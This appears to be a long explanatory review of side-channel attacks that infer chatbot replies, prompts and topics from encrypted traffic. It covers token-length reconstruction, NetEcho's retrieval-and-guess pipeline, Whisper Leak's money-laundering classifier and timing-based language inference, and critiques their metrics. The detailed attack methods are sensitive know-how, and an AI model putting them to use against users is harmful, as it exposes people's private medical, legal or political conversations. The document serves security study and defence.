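| Microsoft Copilot | 40.9% | 30.2% | 5.9% |

Buffering (holding tokens back to send them together) reduced the success rate only slightly for ChatGPT and the marketplace. It reduced the rate more for Copilot, whose first message already hid the lengths of the first two tokens. With buffering, no Copilot guess matched the original exactly. Sending all tokens in pairs was the most effective obstacle, but about one guess in six still passed the threshold.

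The marketplace result matches that for perfect sequences, while the result for ChatGPT in a browser is about 15 percentage points lower. Both services used GPT-4, so the model does not explain the gap.

The team did not train on any Copilot replies, and concluded that the attack can transfer between assistants. Mirsky told Ars Technica that such a tool, once built, could work on other services "with no additional effort". But the paper lists Copilot as a GPT-4 product, so the Copilot result is weak evidence that the attack would transfer to assistants built on unrelated models. Weiss and colleagues are more cautious in the instructions published with their code, where they recommend retraining for other services or topics.

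### Easy phrases, and what they reveal about the prompt

Openings are the easiest part of a reply to reconstruct because assistants often reuse them. The models were good at recognising disclaimers, such as a statement that the assistant has no personal beliefs, and templates like "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for". Lists are also easier because their numbers and line breaks reveal the text's structure.

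Besides "Yellowstone National Park", the models often recovered "The Road Not Taken" and "renewable energy sources" perfectly. They also reconstructed a complete sentence about how Greece's economic crisis affected small businesses in Athens. Weiss and colleagues report that this topic was absent from the training data.

In a statement to Ars Technica, Microsoft argued that the attack was unlikely to predict "specific details like names". This is compatible with the Greek example, because well-known places and events are predictable from the words around them. A stranger's surname is harder to recover because the context usually doesn't reveal it and many other surnames have the same length.

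The observer cannot use this method on the prompt, because the prompt is sent as one message. But the reply often makes the prompt obvious. Assistants may repeat the question before answering it, and a reply about the legal side of divorce leaves little doubt about what the user asked. A reply's opening alone can be enough, because it tends to name the subject.

A refusal can be especially revealing because it combines a stock phrase with a description of the forbidden request. Weiss and colleagues give the example "I can't assist with creating content that could be used for phishing". They expected refusals to be easy to reconstruct but could not test this because their dataset contained none.

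### What has changed since 2024

The published success rates apply to services as they were in early 2024, before most of the vendors changed their systems. In 2025, *NetEcho* found that some of other companies' chatbots built on the vendors' models still sent one token at a time, even when the underlying API grouped or padded its output. The original attack remains relevant to these products, but an observer would need to train a model on their current replies. A model trained on older replies with phrases like "As an AI language model" would be less useful against an assistant that no longer writes this way.

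Weiss and colleagues released their code, trained models and test data, so other researchers can repeat the main experiment without access to a vulnerable service. The program takes token lengths as input because, they explain, each company formats its traffic differently and changes the format regularly. Repeating the experiment would therefore confirm the 2024 figures but not show how well the attack works on a service today.

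Later researchers have mostly adapted the method to other purposes. McDonald and Bar Or borrowed the idea of adding symbols to a language model's vocabulary, using 50 for ranges of packet sizes and 50 for ranges of delays. They used their model only to detect whether a conversation was about a chosen subject. Pouryousef and colleagues complain that results in this field can't be compared because studies use different datasets and assumptions. Their 2026 benchmark covers recognizing models, prompt types and tasks, but not reconstructing text.

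Language models have also improved since 2024, which helps the observer. *NetEcho* addressed the problem seen in the film studio example by penalising or ruling out text of the wrong length as the model generated it. *Detokenization Leaks* kept the two-model design but used Flan-T5-XL, which has about 3 billion parameters, roughly four times as many as T5-large. It replaced the length symbols with 64 symbols for patterns of memory use on the victim's computer. For whole UltraChat replies, the AI judge accepted between 57% and 87% of the guesses, depending on the computer, software and model under attack. These rates are well above the 38% from 2024, but the signal and the measure of success both differed, so the rates don't show how much a larger model would improve an attack on network traffic.

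## Recovering the prompt as well as the reply

The user's prompt travels to the service in one piece, so an observer has to infer it from the reply, and many different questions could lead to similar answers.

*NetEcho*, published in October 2025, describes an attack designed to recover both the prompt and the reply from encrypted traffic. Weiss and colleagues had trained language models to translate token lengths into text, which tied each model to one way of sending tokens. The NetEcho team mostly used ready-made language models and a store of example conversations, and trained only a small model to compare traffic traces with texts.

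The attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records the traffic. Once the attacker has the victim's trace, a program looks up stored conversations with similar traces, and a language model writes a reply that fits the observed lengths. Another model guesses the prompt. The attacker then sends that guess to the application and checks whether the new trace resembles the victim's.

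### Tokens per group and characters per group

The attack uses two signals: how many tokens arrive together, and how many characters they contain in total. Suppose that a service sends the sentence about the rash in four groups:

| Group | Tokens per group | Characters per group |
|---|---|---|
| "I need" | 2 | 6 |
| " more details about" | 3 | 19 |
| " your rash" | 2 | 10 |
| "." | 1 | 1 |

A group can be one packet that holds several tokens, or several packets that arrive almost at once. If every token has its own packet, the observer also learns the length of each token.

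The number of tokens per group is not always informative. The API for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, put two tokens in nearly every packet, so the attack had to rely on the character counts.

### Looking up similar conversations

To build the store, the attacker sends the application thousands of prompts on subjects the victim is likely to ask about, and saves each prompt and reply with the trace they produced. The attacker assumes that similar conversations produce similar traces.

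A retrieval model then matches traces to texts. One part turns a trace into an embedding, and the other part does the same for a text. The team trained the two parts together so that each trace's embedding would be close to that of its own conversation and far from the others. The standard form of this training objective, called InfoNCE, is:

L = −log [ exp(s(τ, c) / k) / Σ exp(s(τ, c′) / k) ]

Here τ is a trace, c is the conversation that produced it, and s is the similarity of their embeddings. The sum runs over all conversations c′ in a training batch, including c, and the constant k controls how strongly training penalises near misses. The loss L is small when the trace is much more similar to its own conversation than to any other. The team reports that the trained model matched about 80% of traces to the right content.

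### Writing a reply that fits the lengths

A language model on the attacker's computer receives the retrieved conversations and the likely subject, and writes a reply in the same style. At each step, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v). If the observer knows that the next token has length tᵢ, the program rules out all tokens of other lengths:

p′(v) ∝ p(v) if |v| = tᵢ, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise

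If the observer knows only the total for a group, the model generates tokens without restriction until the last one in the group. For that token, the program heavily penalises any option that would make the total wrong.

In the sentence about the rash, the two tokens after "I need" have lengths 5 and 8, which add up to 13. The table shows tests of some alternatives, assuming each word is one token.

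| Continuation | Lengths | Fits 5 and 8 | Fits a total of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| " more details" | 5, 8 | Yes | Yes |
| " your history" | 5, 8 | Yes | Yes |
| " a photograph" | 2, 11 | No | Yes |
| " more information" | 5, 12 | No | No |

The lengths can't distinguish "more details" from "your history", so the choice between them depends on the model's probabilities and the retrieved examples. The program develops 30 candidate replies in parallel and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

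An unusually low probability suggests that the examples were about the wrong subject, because the model then fits unsuitable words to the observed lengths. The program then retrieves new examples from the next most likely subjects.

### Guessing the prompt and testing the guess

To guess the prompt, the program ranks the prompts of the retrieved conversations by how closely their traces match the victim's. It gives this list and the reconstructed reply to a reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o4-mini. The prompts in the list, which the paper calls a "semantic gradient", get steadily closer to the target, and the model writes three new versions that should be closer still.

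The attacker sends all three to the application and selects the one whose trace is most like the victim's. If it's a better match than the earlier examples, the attacker adds it to the store, and the process repeats for up to three rounds.

In *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, Li and Klabjan (2024) used a similar loop for replies the attacker can read. They found that a guess based on a single reply tended to include details that weren't in the prompt. In an example about start-up ideas, the guess mentioned "customer service" and "cybersecurity", which came only from the reply. Guesses improved when the model received five replies to the same prompt. A network observer will usually have only one, and can compare traces but not words.

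The loop also depends on the application answering the same prompt in much the same way each time. When the NetEcho team sent prompts to DeepSeek twice, the traces differed only slightly. The lengths of GPT's replies also matched well, although the grouping sometimes changed. Caching can interfere too. When the team repeated a query to o4-mini soon after the first, the service put more text into each packet, which made the trace harder to interpret.

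### The test conversations

The team tested the attack on medical and legal conversations. The medical data came from *DDXPlus* (2022), a collection of about 1.3 million synthetic patients covering 49 diseases, 110 symptoms and 113 items of medical history. The team turned these records into questions about which disease from a given list best matched the symptoms.

The legal prompts were contract clauses from company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *LexGLUE* (2021) had already narrowed this collection to 80,000 clauses in the 100 most common categories. NetEcho's main tests used ten subjects from each field.

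Four of the six victim set-ups used commercial models: DeepSeek's chatbot, its API, the GPT-4o API, and a chatbot that the team built on a GPT model. For the other two, the team ran Qwen3-32B, an open model, on its own computers with a program called vLLM. The team selected 100 victim conversations for each combination of set-up and field, or 1,200 in all. These conversations came from the same datasets as the attacker's stored examples but were not among them.

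### Results for replies and prompts

The next table shows edit similarity for replies and cosine similarity for prompts. Edit similarity is based on how many single-character changes it takes to turn one text into the other, and identical texts score 1. The bottom row, the baseline, shows how similar the retrieved examples were to the victim's conversation before any reconstruction.

| Set-up | Lengths observed | Medical reply (edit) | Legal reply (edit) | Medical prompt (cosine) | Legal prompt (cosine) |
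|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chatbot | Each token | 0.449 | 0.896 | 0.961 | 0.547 |
| DeepSeek API | Group totals | 0.376 | 0.707 | 0.940 | 0.540 |
| GPT-4o API | Group totals | 0.474 | 0.493 | 0.937 | 0.562 |
| GPT-based chatbot | Each token | 0.845 | 0.857 | 0.962 | 0.580 |
| vLLM chatbot | Each token | 0.480 | 0.940 | 0.962 | 0.571 |
| vLLM API | Group totals | 0.326 | 0.719 | 0.937 | 0.567 |
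| Retrieved examples | None | 0.320 | 0.416 | 0.943 | 0.470 |

The attack recovered much of the wording of legal replies, especially when it had the length of every token. When the team gave the local model the victim's actual prompt but no lengths, its legal replies had an edit similarity of only 0.42, about the same as the retrieved examples. The lengths therefore revealed details of the wording that someone who knew only the prompt could not have predicted.

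Medical replies improved more than legal ones with the GPT-4o API and the GPT-based chatbot, but less with the DeepSeek and vLLM APIs, where the reconstructed medical replies shared fewer words with the originals than the retrieved examples did. Group totals let more wrong words fit by chance, and the team found that errors built up in longer replies.

The attack hardly improved on the retrieved medical prompts. These already had a cosine similarity of 0.943 to the victim's prompts, and the attack raised this to 0.962 at best. In three of the six set-ups, the similarity ended slightly below the baseline. The prompts all asked the same kind of question, and the patients had similar complaints. According to *CLIMB* (2026), which uses the same records, all 49 diseases are associated with coughs, sore throats or breathing difficulties.

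Legal prompts are a better test because the clauses differ more from one another. The attack raised the cosine similarity on them from 0.470 to between 0.540 and 0.580, but the guesses are still far from the original clauses.

A better reconstruction of the reply did little to improve the guess at the prompt. The edit similarity of legal replies ranged from 0.49 with the GPT-4o API to 0.94 with the vLLM chatbot, yet the prompts scored 0.562 and 0.571. The paper describes the recovered reply as crucial to recovering legal prompts, but these results suggest a rough reconstruction is nearly as useful as an almost exact copy.

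Recovering a prompt from its reply is difficult even for someone who can read the reply. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to generate a prompt backwards from the exact text of one reply. It recovered 65% of short prompts exactly when the replies came from the model it had learned to reverse, but only 17% when they came from a different model family. The cosine similarity fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

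### What the 95% success rate measures

The team reports that the attack succeeded on about 95% of conversations, with rates for individual set-ups ranging from 78.6% to 100%. A conversation counted as a success if the average similarity across the prompt and the reply was at least 0.5. The team took this threshold from Weiss and colleagues, who had chosen it for segments of replies on many different subjects.

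Averaging lets a well-guessed reply make up for a poorly guessed prompt. With the DeepSeek chatbot, for instance, legal replies had an average cosine similarity of 0.958, so a conversation with that reply score would pass even if the guessed prompt scored only 0.05.

The paper doesn't specify which similarity scores go into the average. The average can't be based on cosine similarity alone if the published averages cover the same conversations. For medical conversations with the vLLM API, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 across prompts and replies, but 21.4% of the conversations failed. If that many had cosine similarities below 0.5, the overall average could not have exceeded 0.89, even with perfect scores for the rest. The sample size is also unclear, because rates such as 93.3% are impossible with exactly 100 conversations.

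The team used three scores: edit similarity, cosine similarity and ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. According to the paper's summary, the attack recovered 65% of medical replies, 80% of medical prompts, 80% of legal replies and 55% of legal prompts. Averaging the three scores over all six set-ups gives nearly the same numbers, so these percentages appear to be similarity scores, not shares of the text recovered. The table compares these averages with the same averages for the retrieved examples.

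| Text | Retrieved examples | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Medical replies | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Medical prompts | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Legal replies | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Legal prompts | 0.42 | 0.53 |

On this scale, the retrieved examples average 0.69 for medical conversations and 0.52 for legal ones, both already above the threshold. With cosine similarity alone, they would score 0.90 and 0.66. The team gives no success rate for the retrieved examples, so it is unclear how much of the 95% came from reconstruction. An attacker who only copied the best matches from the store might have passed the test most of the time.

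This problem has misled researchers before. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an attempt, published in 2019, to reconstruct records from the 2010 US census. The attempt seemed to expose a serious weakness, but other researchers then compared it with a random reconstruction, and the results suggested that it had greatly overestimated the risk. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks on machine learning, recommends reporting how much an attack improves on a suitable baseline.

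A high similarity score can also hide mistakes in the private details. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) compared several methods, one of which had a cosine similarity of 0.94 but recovered only 4% of prompts exactly. The scores also depend on the embedding model. Li and Klabjan's method scored 0.90 with one OpenAI embedding model and 0.71 with another. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) warns that high similarity scores don't directly measure the recovery of names, numbers or personal attributes.

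For the medical conversations, it would be more useful to know how many of each patient's symptoms the attack got right. The team could have checked this, because the records list the symptoms. The attack can do harm even without recovering any symptoms, because in most set-ups a classifier could usually identify the subject of a medical conversation from the trace alone.

### What the attacker needs

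The attacker must know which model the victim is using and have access to the same application. The team's example is a curious co-worker who monitors a shared network. The attacker must also be able to predict the conversation's general subject, because the store must contain similar conversations.

The attack is fairly cheap. The team spent about $40 collecting conversations from commercial services and another $15 on API calls during the attacks, not counting the cost of running its own hardware. The 1,200 reconstructions took about 150 hours of GPU time, or 7.5 minutes each, and collecting the Qwen conversations took another 80 hours.

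The local model needs a tokenizer similar to the victim's, or the length constraint will rule out correct words. For GPT, the team used Qwen3-32B because its tokenizer splits ordinary English in much the same way as GPT's. To measure the effect of a mismatch, the team attacked the vLLM set-ups with a different local model, whose tokenizer was a variant of Qwen's with a smaller vocabulary. On legal conversations, the similarity scores for the first attempt fell by 9.2% for the chatbot and 3.1% for the API. Because the tokenizers were closely related, the test doesn't show what would happen with an unrelated one.

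Each test covered a single turn. In a longer session, an attacker who sent only the guessed prompt would lack the rest of the context, so even a correct guess could produce a different trace.

### Unfamiliar conversations and many topics

*SkillWatermark* (2026) argues that the success of attacks that train classifiers on recorded traffic depends on whether the prompt was in the training data, since users can ask almost anything. The NetEcho team examined part of this problem by expanding the legal test from 10 topics to 100, collecting 80,000 conversations with the GPT-based services at a cost of about $1,000. The topics were unevenly represented, and the rarest types of clause had less than 1% as many examples as the most common.

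By the same measure as before, the attack succeeded on 97.9% of conversations in one set-up, apparently the chatbot, and 87.6% in the other. Among the most common topics, recovery got worse as the number of examples fell. Beyond roughly the top 15% of topics, having fewer examples made little difference, and the results stayed above the baseline.

The team also looked at the 5% of conversations least like anything in the store. The attack recovered these less well, with average similarity scores of about 0.5, but the gain over baseline was about the same as for other conversations. This is good evidence that the attack doesn't need a near copy of the victim's prompt, but even the most unusual examples were still contract clauses from the 100 known categories.

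The team also trained one classifier on both the legal and medical data, which added only 0.5% to its error rate. It did not test the full attack on open-ended conversations, where the attacker could not prepare a store of examples for every likely subject.

Some AI systems reveal the prompt through traffic other than the reply. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that run on the user's own computer and visit 70 to 140 web domains while researching a question. They used the network addresses and times of these visits, which an observer can see, to recover over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts, according to a similarity measure they designed.

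## Detecting the subject of a conversation

Recognising the subject of a conversation is easier than recovering its wording. Even the attack by Weiss and colleagues, which was designed to recover the text, revealed the subject of a reply's first segment about four times as often as it reproduced the exact words.

One reason is that the observer can combine many weak clues to answer a single yes-or-no question. If T is the trace, Bayes' rule gives

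odds after seeing T = odds before × P(T | the subject) / P(T | other subjects)

Suppose each packet size in a reply is 5% more likely if the reply is about the subject than if it is about something else. One packet then provides almost no evidence, but 200 packets multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A few misleading packets make little difference to the combined odds, but someone reconstructing the text has to use the same 200 measurements to choose every word, and a few wrong choices can change the meaning.

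Whisper Leak can detect a conversation's subject without exact token lengths, so it can work even if a service groups or pads its tokens in a way that hides those lengths. In a podcast interview in December 2025, McDonald and Bar Or named this as the main difference between their attack and the earlier one.

### The Whisper Leak experiment

In a Microsoft study published in November 2025, McDonald and Bar Or chose the legality of money laundering as the subject to detect. They had a language model write 100 versions of the question, ranging from "Is money laundering illegal?" to "How has legislation evolved to combat money laundering?" They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, producing up to 10,000 recordings per model. For comparison, they also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each, such as "What does job screening mean?"

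If a service stored its results and answered faster when the same question was sent 100 times, a classifier could learn to recognise repeated questions instead of questions about money laundering. To prevent this, the researchers inserted extra spaces at random places in every question and shuffled the order. They also set each model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to a high value so that the replies would vary. Collecting the data for one provider took about a week on a virtual machine, according to the McDonald and Bar Or interview.

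From each reply, the researchers extracted the sizes of the TLS records and the gaps between them. They trained three kinds of classifier on these numbers. The first, LightGBM, builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors made by the earlier ones. The second, an LSTM, is a neural network that reads a sequence step by step, here in both directions. The third, DistilBERT, is a small language model already trained on ordinary text, which received the sizes and delays as symbols. Each classifier had three versions, using sizes, timings or both.

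The training data included 80 of the 100 versions of the question, and the researchers kept the other 20 for testing. A classifier therefore couldn't succeed just by recognising the traces of questions it had already seen. They repeated the experiment five times with different random splits and reported the median score.

### Precision, recall and AUPRC

A classifier estimates the probability that each recording is about the subject, and the observer flags those above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the subject, and recall is the share of conversations about the subject that the observer flags. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall.

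McDonald and Bar Or summarised this trade-off with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve shows the precision at each level of recall as the threshold changes. Suppose four recordings are ranked from most to least suspicious, and the first and third are about money laundering. Flagging only the first gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. To find the other target, the observer has to flag three recordings, so precision falls to 67%. A common way to estimate the area is to average the precision at each target found, which gives (100% + 67%) / 2, or about 83%. A perfect ranking scores 100%.

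The AUPRC of a random ranking is roughly the share of targets in the test data, so a reported AUPRC means little without that share. The full data had 10,000 recordings about money laundering and 11,716 about other things, though the paper calls it highly imbalanced. The 20 held-out versions supplied 2,000 test recordings. The paper doesn't specify how many of the unrelated recordings were in the test, but a fifth of them would be about 2,343. A random ranking would then score 2,000 / 4,343, or 46%, almost exactly the lowest score in the paper's results.

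The AUPRC of 98% comes from a test in which nearly half of the conversations were about money laundering. It isn't the percentage of conversations that the classifier labelled correctly, although SecurityWeek reported it as "98% accuracy".

### Results for the 28 models

According to the paper, 17 of the 28 models had an AUPRC above 98%. But in its results table, only 12 of those 17 are above 98%. One is at exactly 98.0%, and the other four are between 97.1% and 97.8%, so the discrepancy is small.

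The table below shows some of the results. Each score is the best that any of the three classifiers achieved, and the last column is the paper's estimate of how many tokens the service sent at a time.

| Model and provider | Best overall | Sizes only | Timings only | Tokens per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.3% | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 99.9% | 99.9% | 61.0% | 1.0 |
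| Qwen2.5 Turbo (Alibaba) | 99.0% | 98.9% | 71.9% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 98.6% | 76.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.4% | 93.2% | 81.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 80.1% | 80.0% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 84.0% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 17.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 83.5% | 81.6% | 82.8% | 55.3 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 77.5% | 74.9% | 57.6% | 1.0 |
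| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 71.2% | 70.5% | 67.7% | 2.2 |

For most models, sizes were far more informative than timings. The LSTM's mean score across all 28 models was about 89% with sizes alone and 71% with timings alone. (The paper gives an "average" of 97.1% for sizes, which is close to the median.)

Timings mattered more when the service sent many tokens at a time. They were slightly more useful than sizes for the Gemini models, and for Claude 3 Haiku, timings and sizes together scored 11 percentage points higher than either alone. Elsewhere, adding timings made little difference or even lowered the score. With one small Llama model, the LSTM's score fell from 97.8% with sizes alone to 76.3% with both. Extra information can't make an ideal classifier worse, so this drop suggests that the results depend heavily on training.

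The number of tokens sent at a time doesn't explain which models were hard to classify. Alibaba's services sent more than four at a time, yet the attack worked almost perfectly on them. Amazon's Nova Pro apparently sent one at a time and was among the most resistant. The paper suggests that differences in the models' design may play a part but doesn't test this.

The provider matters as well as the model. GPT-4.1 mini scored 98.0% on OpenAI's service and 89.7% on Microsoft's, but part of this gap may be due to the particular recordings. The researchers later recorded GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's service again to test defences. LightGBM, using sizes and timings, scored 97.5% on the new undefended traffic, up from 91.3% the first time. The researchers may have prepared the two datasets differently, but the change is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between models.

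Raising the temperature to vary the replies offered little protection. The researchers tested GPT-4o on Microsoft's service at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no statistically significant difference between the lower and higher settings.

The classifiers also used information other than the reply's total length. In an informal demonstration that McDonald and Bar Or described on the podcast, the estimated probability that the conversation was about money laundering approached 1 while the model was still writing.

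### When the subject is rare

In real traffic, very few people are likely to be asking about the legality of money laundering at any given time. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated what would happen if there were 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the subject. The calculation uses the false-positive rate, which is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags:

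precision = recall / (recall + 10,000 × false-positive rate)

The paper reports 100% precision for 17 models at recalls of 5%, 10% and 20%. For eight of them, precision was still 100% at 50% recall. In a blog post about the research, Microsoft presented this as a scenario with "no false alarms", in which a government or internet provider could reliably identify people asking about sensitive topics.

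The less impressive figures in the same table suggest that the test was too small to support this. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini has a precision of 100% at 20% recall but only 10.5% at 50% recall. Three other models also have exactly 10.5% at that level. A single false positive among 2,343 unrelated recordings would produce this number:

0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 × 1/2,343) = 10.5%

At a recall of 10%, one false positive gives a precision of 2.3%, which appears four times in the table. At a recall of 50%, three false positives give 3.8% and four give 2.8%, and both values also appear. A few entries, including one of 3.2%, don't fit a whole number of errors, so the calculation doesn't fully explain how the researchers got their results. But the repeated values are strong evidence that each projection is based on a test set of about this size.

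If so, 100% precision means that the classifier made no mistakes on roughly 2,343 unrelated conversations. That is a good result, but the true error rate on such conversations could still be well above zero. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in n conversations is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/2,343, or one error in 781 conversations.

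The next table applies different error rates to a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering. Recall is 20%, so the observer finds 20 of the 100.

| False-positive rate | Unrelated conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 95% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 2,343 | 427 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 781 | 1,280 | 1.5% |

A test with no errors in 2,343 conversations is compatible with every row. Precision could be close to 100%, or 98 of every 100 flagged conversations could be about something else. To show with the same confidence that precision was at least 50%, the researchers would have needed about 150,000 unrelated recordings with no false positives.

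The five repetitions help only a little. Even if the test sets together covered all 11,716 unrelated questions and the classifiers never made a mistake, the lower limit on precision would rise to just 7%. The researchers collected a larger dataset of 121,111 recordings for GPT-4o on Microsoft's service. About 109,000 of these were unrelated to money laundering, but the paper reports only the AUPRC for this dataset, not the precision for rare subjects.

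McDonald and Bar Or warn in their paper that the projections extrapolate from the test data and should be interpreted conservatively, and the Microsoft post describes them as "inherently limited by the volume and diversity of our collected data". But neither the paper nor the post gives a margin of error, and the paper's abstract repeats the 100% figure.

The attack could still do harm at low precision. Without the trace, a random conversation in this example has about a 0.01% chance of being about money laundering. A precision of 1.5% is 150 times higher, so the attack would give an investigator a much shorter list of people to watch, though nearly all of them would be on it by mistake. Precision is also higher for subjects that come up more often. With 100 unrelated conversations for each target, instead of 10,000, the most pessimistic error rate in the table would still give a precision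 of 61%.

### Would a real observer do better?

McDonald and Bar Or call their results a "lower bound" on what an attacker could achieve. One reason is that all three classifiers improved with more training recordings in the larger dataset, where DistilBERT had a clear lead over the other two. An intelligence agency could collect far more data than two researchers and design better classifiers.

Observing the same person repeatedly could also help, because the classifier is unlikely to make two independent mistakes about the same person. Suppose that the classifier has a recall of 20% and wrongly flags one in 2,343 unrelated conversations. Suppose also that everyone has two conversations, and that for every person who asks about money laundering in both, 10,000 people never ask about it. If an observer investigates only people whose conversations were both flagged, the precision rises from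 4.5% to about 96%.

This advantage disappears if people use the service often. If everyone has 100 conversations and the target asks about money laundering in only two, the observer would wrongly select about nine in every 10,000 people and have only about a 5% chance of selecting the target. Repeated observation is therefore most useful against someone who often returns to a subject. Errors also may not be independent, since an accountant who regularly asks about financial rules could trigger the same mistake repeatedly.

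The researchers also expect better results from longer conversations, since each turn provides more data. They tested only single questions, though, and the earlier turns of a real session would also change the trace.

Other differences from real use would make the attack harder. The researchers made their recordings on cloud computers they controlled, and they acknowledge in the paper that varied traffic and network noise could reduce accuracy. Bar Or added in the interview that an attacker might need a separate classifier for each model, because the models behave so differently.

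### One question about one subject

The experiment covers a narrower task than "detecting a topic" suggests. Nearly all of the 100 versions are questions about the law on money laundering, and many are almost identical, such as "Just wondering, is money laundering against the law?" and "I was wondering, is money laundering against the law?" A random split can easily put one of these in the training data and the other in the test data. The test therefore shows that a classifier can recognise new wordings of a familiar question, but not that it could recognise a request for help with hiding cash from a bank. McDonald and Bar Or note that they haven't explored a wider range of related questions.

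The 2,000 test recordings about money laundering come from only 20 wordings, each repeated 100 times, so the recall could be quite different for someone who asked in an unusual way. Bar Or noticed this when trying out the classifier, and said in the McDonald and Bar Or interview that some questions about money laundering received a probability "not very close to one".

The unrelated questions raise a similar doubt, because most have nothing to do with crime or finance. Replies about whether something is legal may share a cautious opening and a list of laws and penalties, whatever the offence. A classifier trained mainly to tell such replies from answers about rainbows and cell division could do well without learning anything specific to money laundering. Bar Or informally tried questions about money and about laundering machines, and the classifier correctly flagged neither. Questions about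 the legality of bribery or tax evasion would be a harder test, since the replies would probably be much more like those about money laundering.

The paper and the Microsoft post suggest that governments could use the attack to find people discussing protests or political dissent, but the experiment didn't include these subjects. The NetEcho team's success in classifying medical conversations suggests that the method can work on subjects other than money laundering. However, their classifier chose from a short list of known subjects and didn't have to pick out one subject from everything else people discuss.

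All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers recorded their traffic before OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced defences. The closest later test is a 2026 benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, who ran small models on their own server and tried to identify which of six types of prompt had produced each reply. They were right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. The types were broad tasks, such as summarising or writing code, so the result supports the general idea that replies reveal something about the prompt. It doesn't show whether an observer could still find a rare subject in the traffic of a current commercial service.

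## What the total length of a reply gives away

A service can hide the size and timing of individual tokens by sending the whole reply at once. An observer can still measure how long the reply took, which depends mainly on how many tokens the model generated. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) uses the token count to infer the language of a translation and the answer to a yes-or-no question.

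### Estimating the number of tokens from the time

Because decode produces tokens at a roughly constant speed, the time for a complete reply is approximately:

total time = time to first token + number of tokens × time per token

Suppose the first token usually takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, including network delay, and the model takes 0.02 seconds per token. If the full reply has arrived after 4.5 seconds, the observer estimates that it has (4.5 − 0.5) / 0.02 = 200 tokens.

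If the network was 0.05 seconds slower than usual, this estimate is 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5 tokens too high. The error is the same for a reply of any length, so it matters little for 200 tokens but a lot for ten. A busy server causes a bigger error. If each token took 0.04 seconds instead of 0.02, the reply had only 100 tokens, and the estimate of 200 is double the true number.

Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4o's traffic. The network delay varied by about 30%, while the time per token varied more than twofold. On computers the team controlled, the correlation between token count and time was at least 0.987 for every model. For GPT-4o it was 0.37, so token count accounted for only about 14% of the variation in time.

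An observer can partly correct for this by sending requests to the same service and measuring its current speed. The team took a measurement every minute from another network in the same city and used the median of five recent ones. This raised the success rate by 6 percentage points on one of the five test days but made little difference on the others. The tests on the team's own servers avoided the problem because each server handled one request at a time, unlike a busy commercial service.

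### Why the language matters

Tokenizers usually build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters or tokens that occur most often in a collection of text. English dominates most of these collections, so common English words become single tokens, while words in other languages often split into many pieces. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares 997 sentences with their translations. The table shows how many tokens the translations needed for each token of English.

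| Language | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 3.19 | 1.89 | 1.26 |
| Hindi | 7.51 | 4.83 | 1.59 |
| Bengali | 9.70 | 5.89 | 1.72 |
| Shan | 19.09 | 15.33 | 8.10 |

The gap has shrunk in OpenAI's tokenizers, but it remains large in some others. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that programming advice in Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as in English with GPT-4o's tokenizer, and 4.5 times as many with Qwen2.5's. Yoruba had the highest ratio for GPT-4o, 2.37, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Its accents and dots probably explain this.

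The number of tokens doesn't identify a language by itself, since a long English text can have as many as a short Hindi one. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it with the sizes of the request and the reply, which encryption leaves visible:

- bytes per token = size of the reply / number of tokens
- length ratio = size of the reply / size of the request

They sent 1,000 sentences per language to each of three translation models and recorded the typical values of both ratios. They then took 50 new translations from English into a single language and tried to identify that language. For the timing test, the user's computer was in Ohio and the server in Oregon. The table gives the average precision across languages.

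| Model | Possible languages | Using the token count | Using the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower | 9 | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| M2M100 | 12 | 77.3% | 75.8% |
| MBart50 | 12 | 80.6% | 81.3% |

Timing the reply worked about as well as knowing its exact token count. Random guessing would have been right 8% to 11% of the time. The attack always recognised Chinese and Russian but often confused related languages. Precision was only 52% for Spanish with Tower and 34% for Portuguese with MBart50.

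The observer also needs many translations. With Tower, precision fell from 82.5% to 66.3% when the observer had only ten requests, and to 48% with one, so somebody who translates a single message is much less exposed than a regular user.

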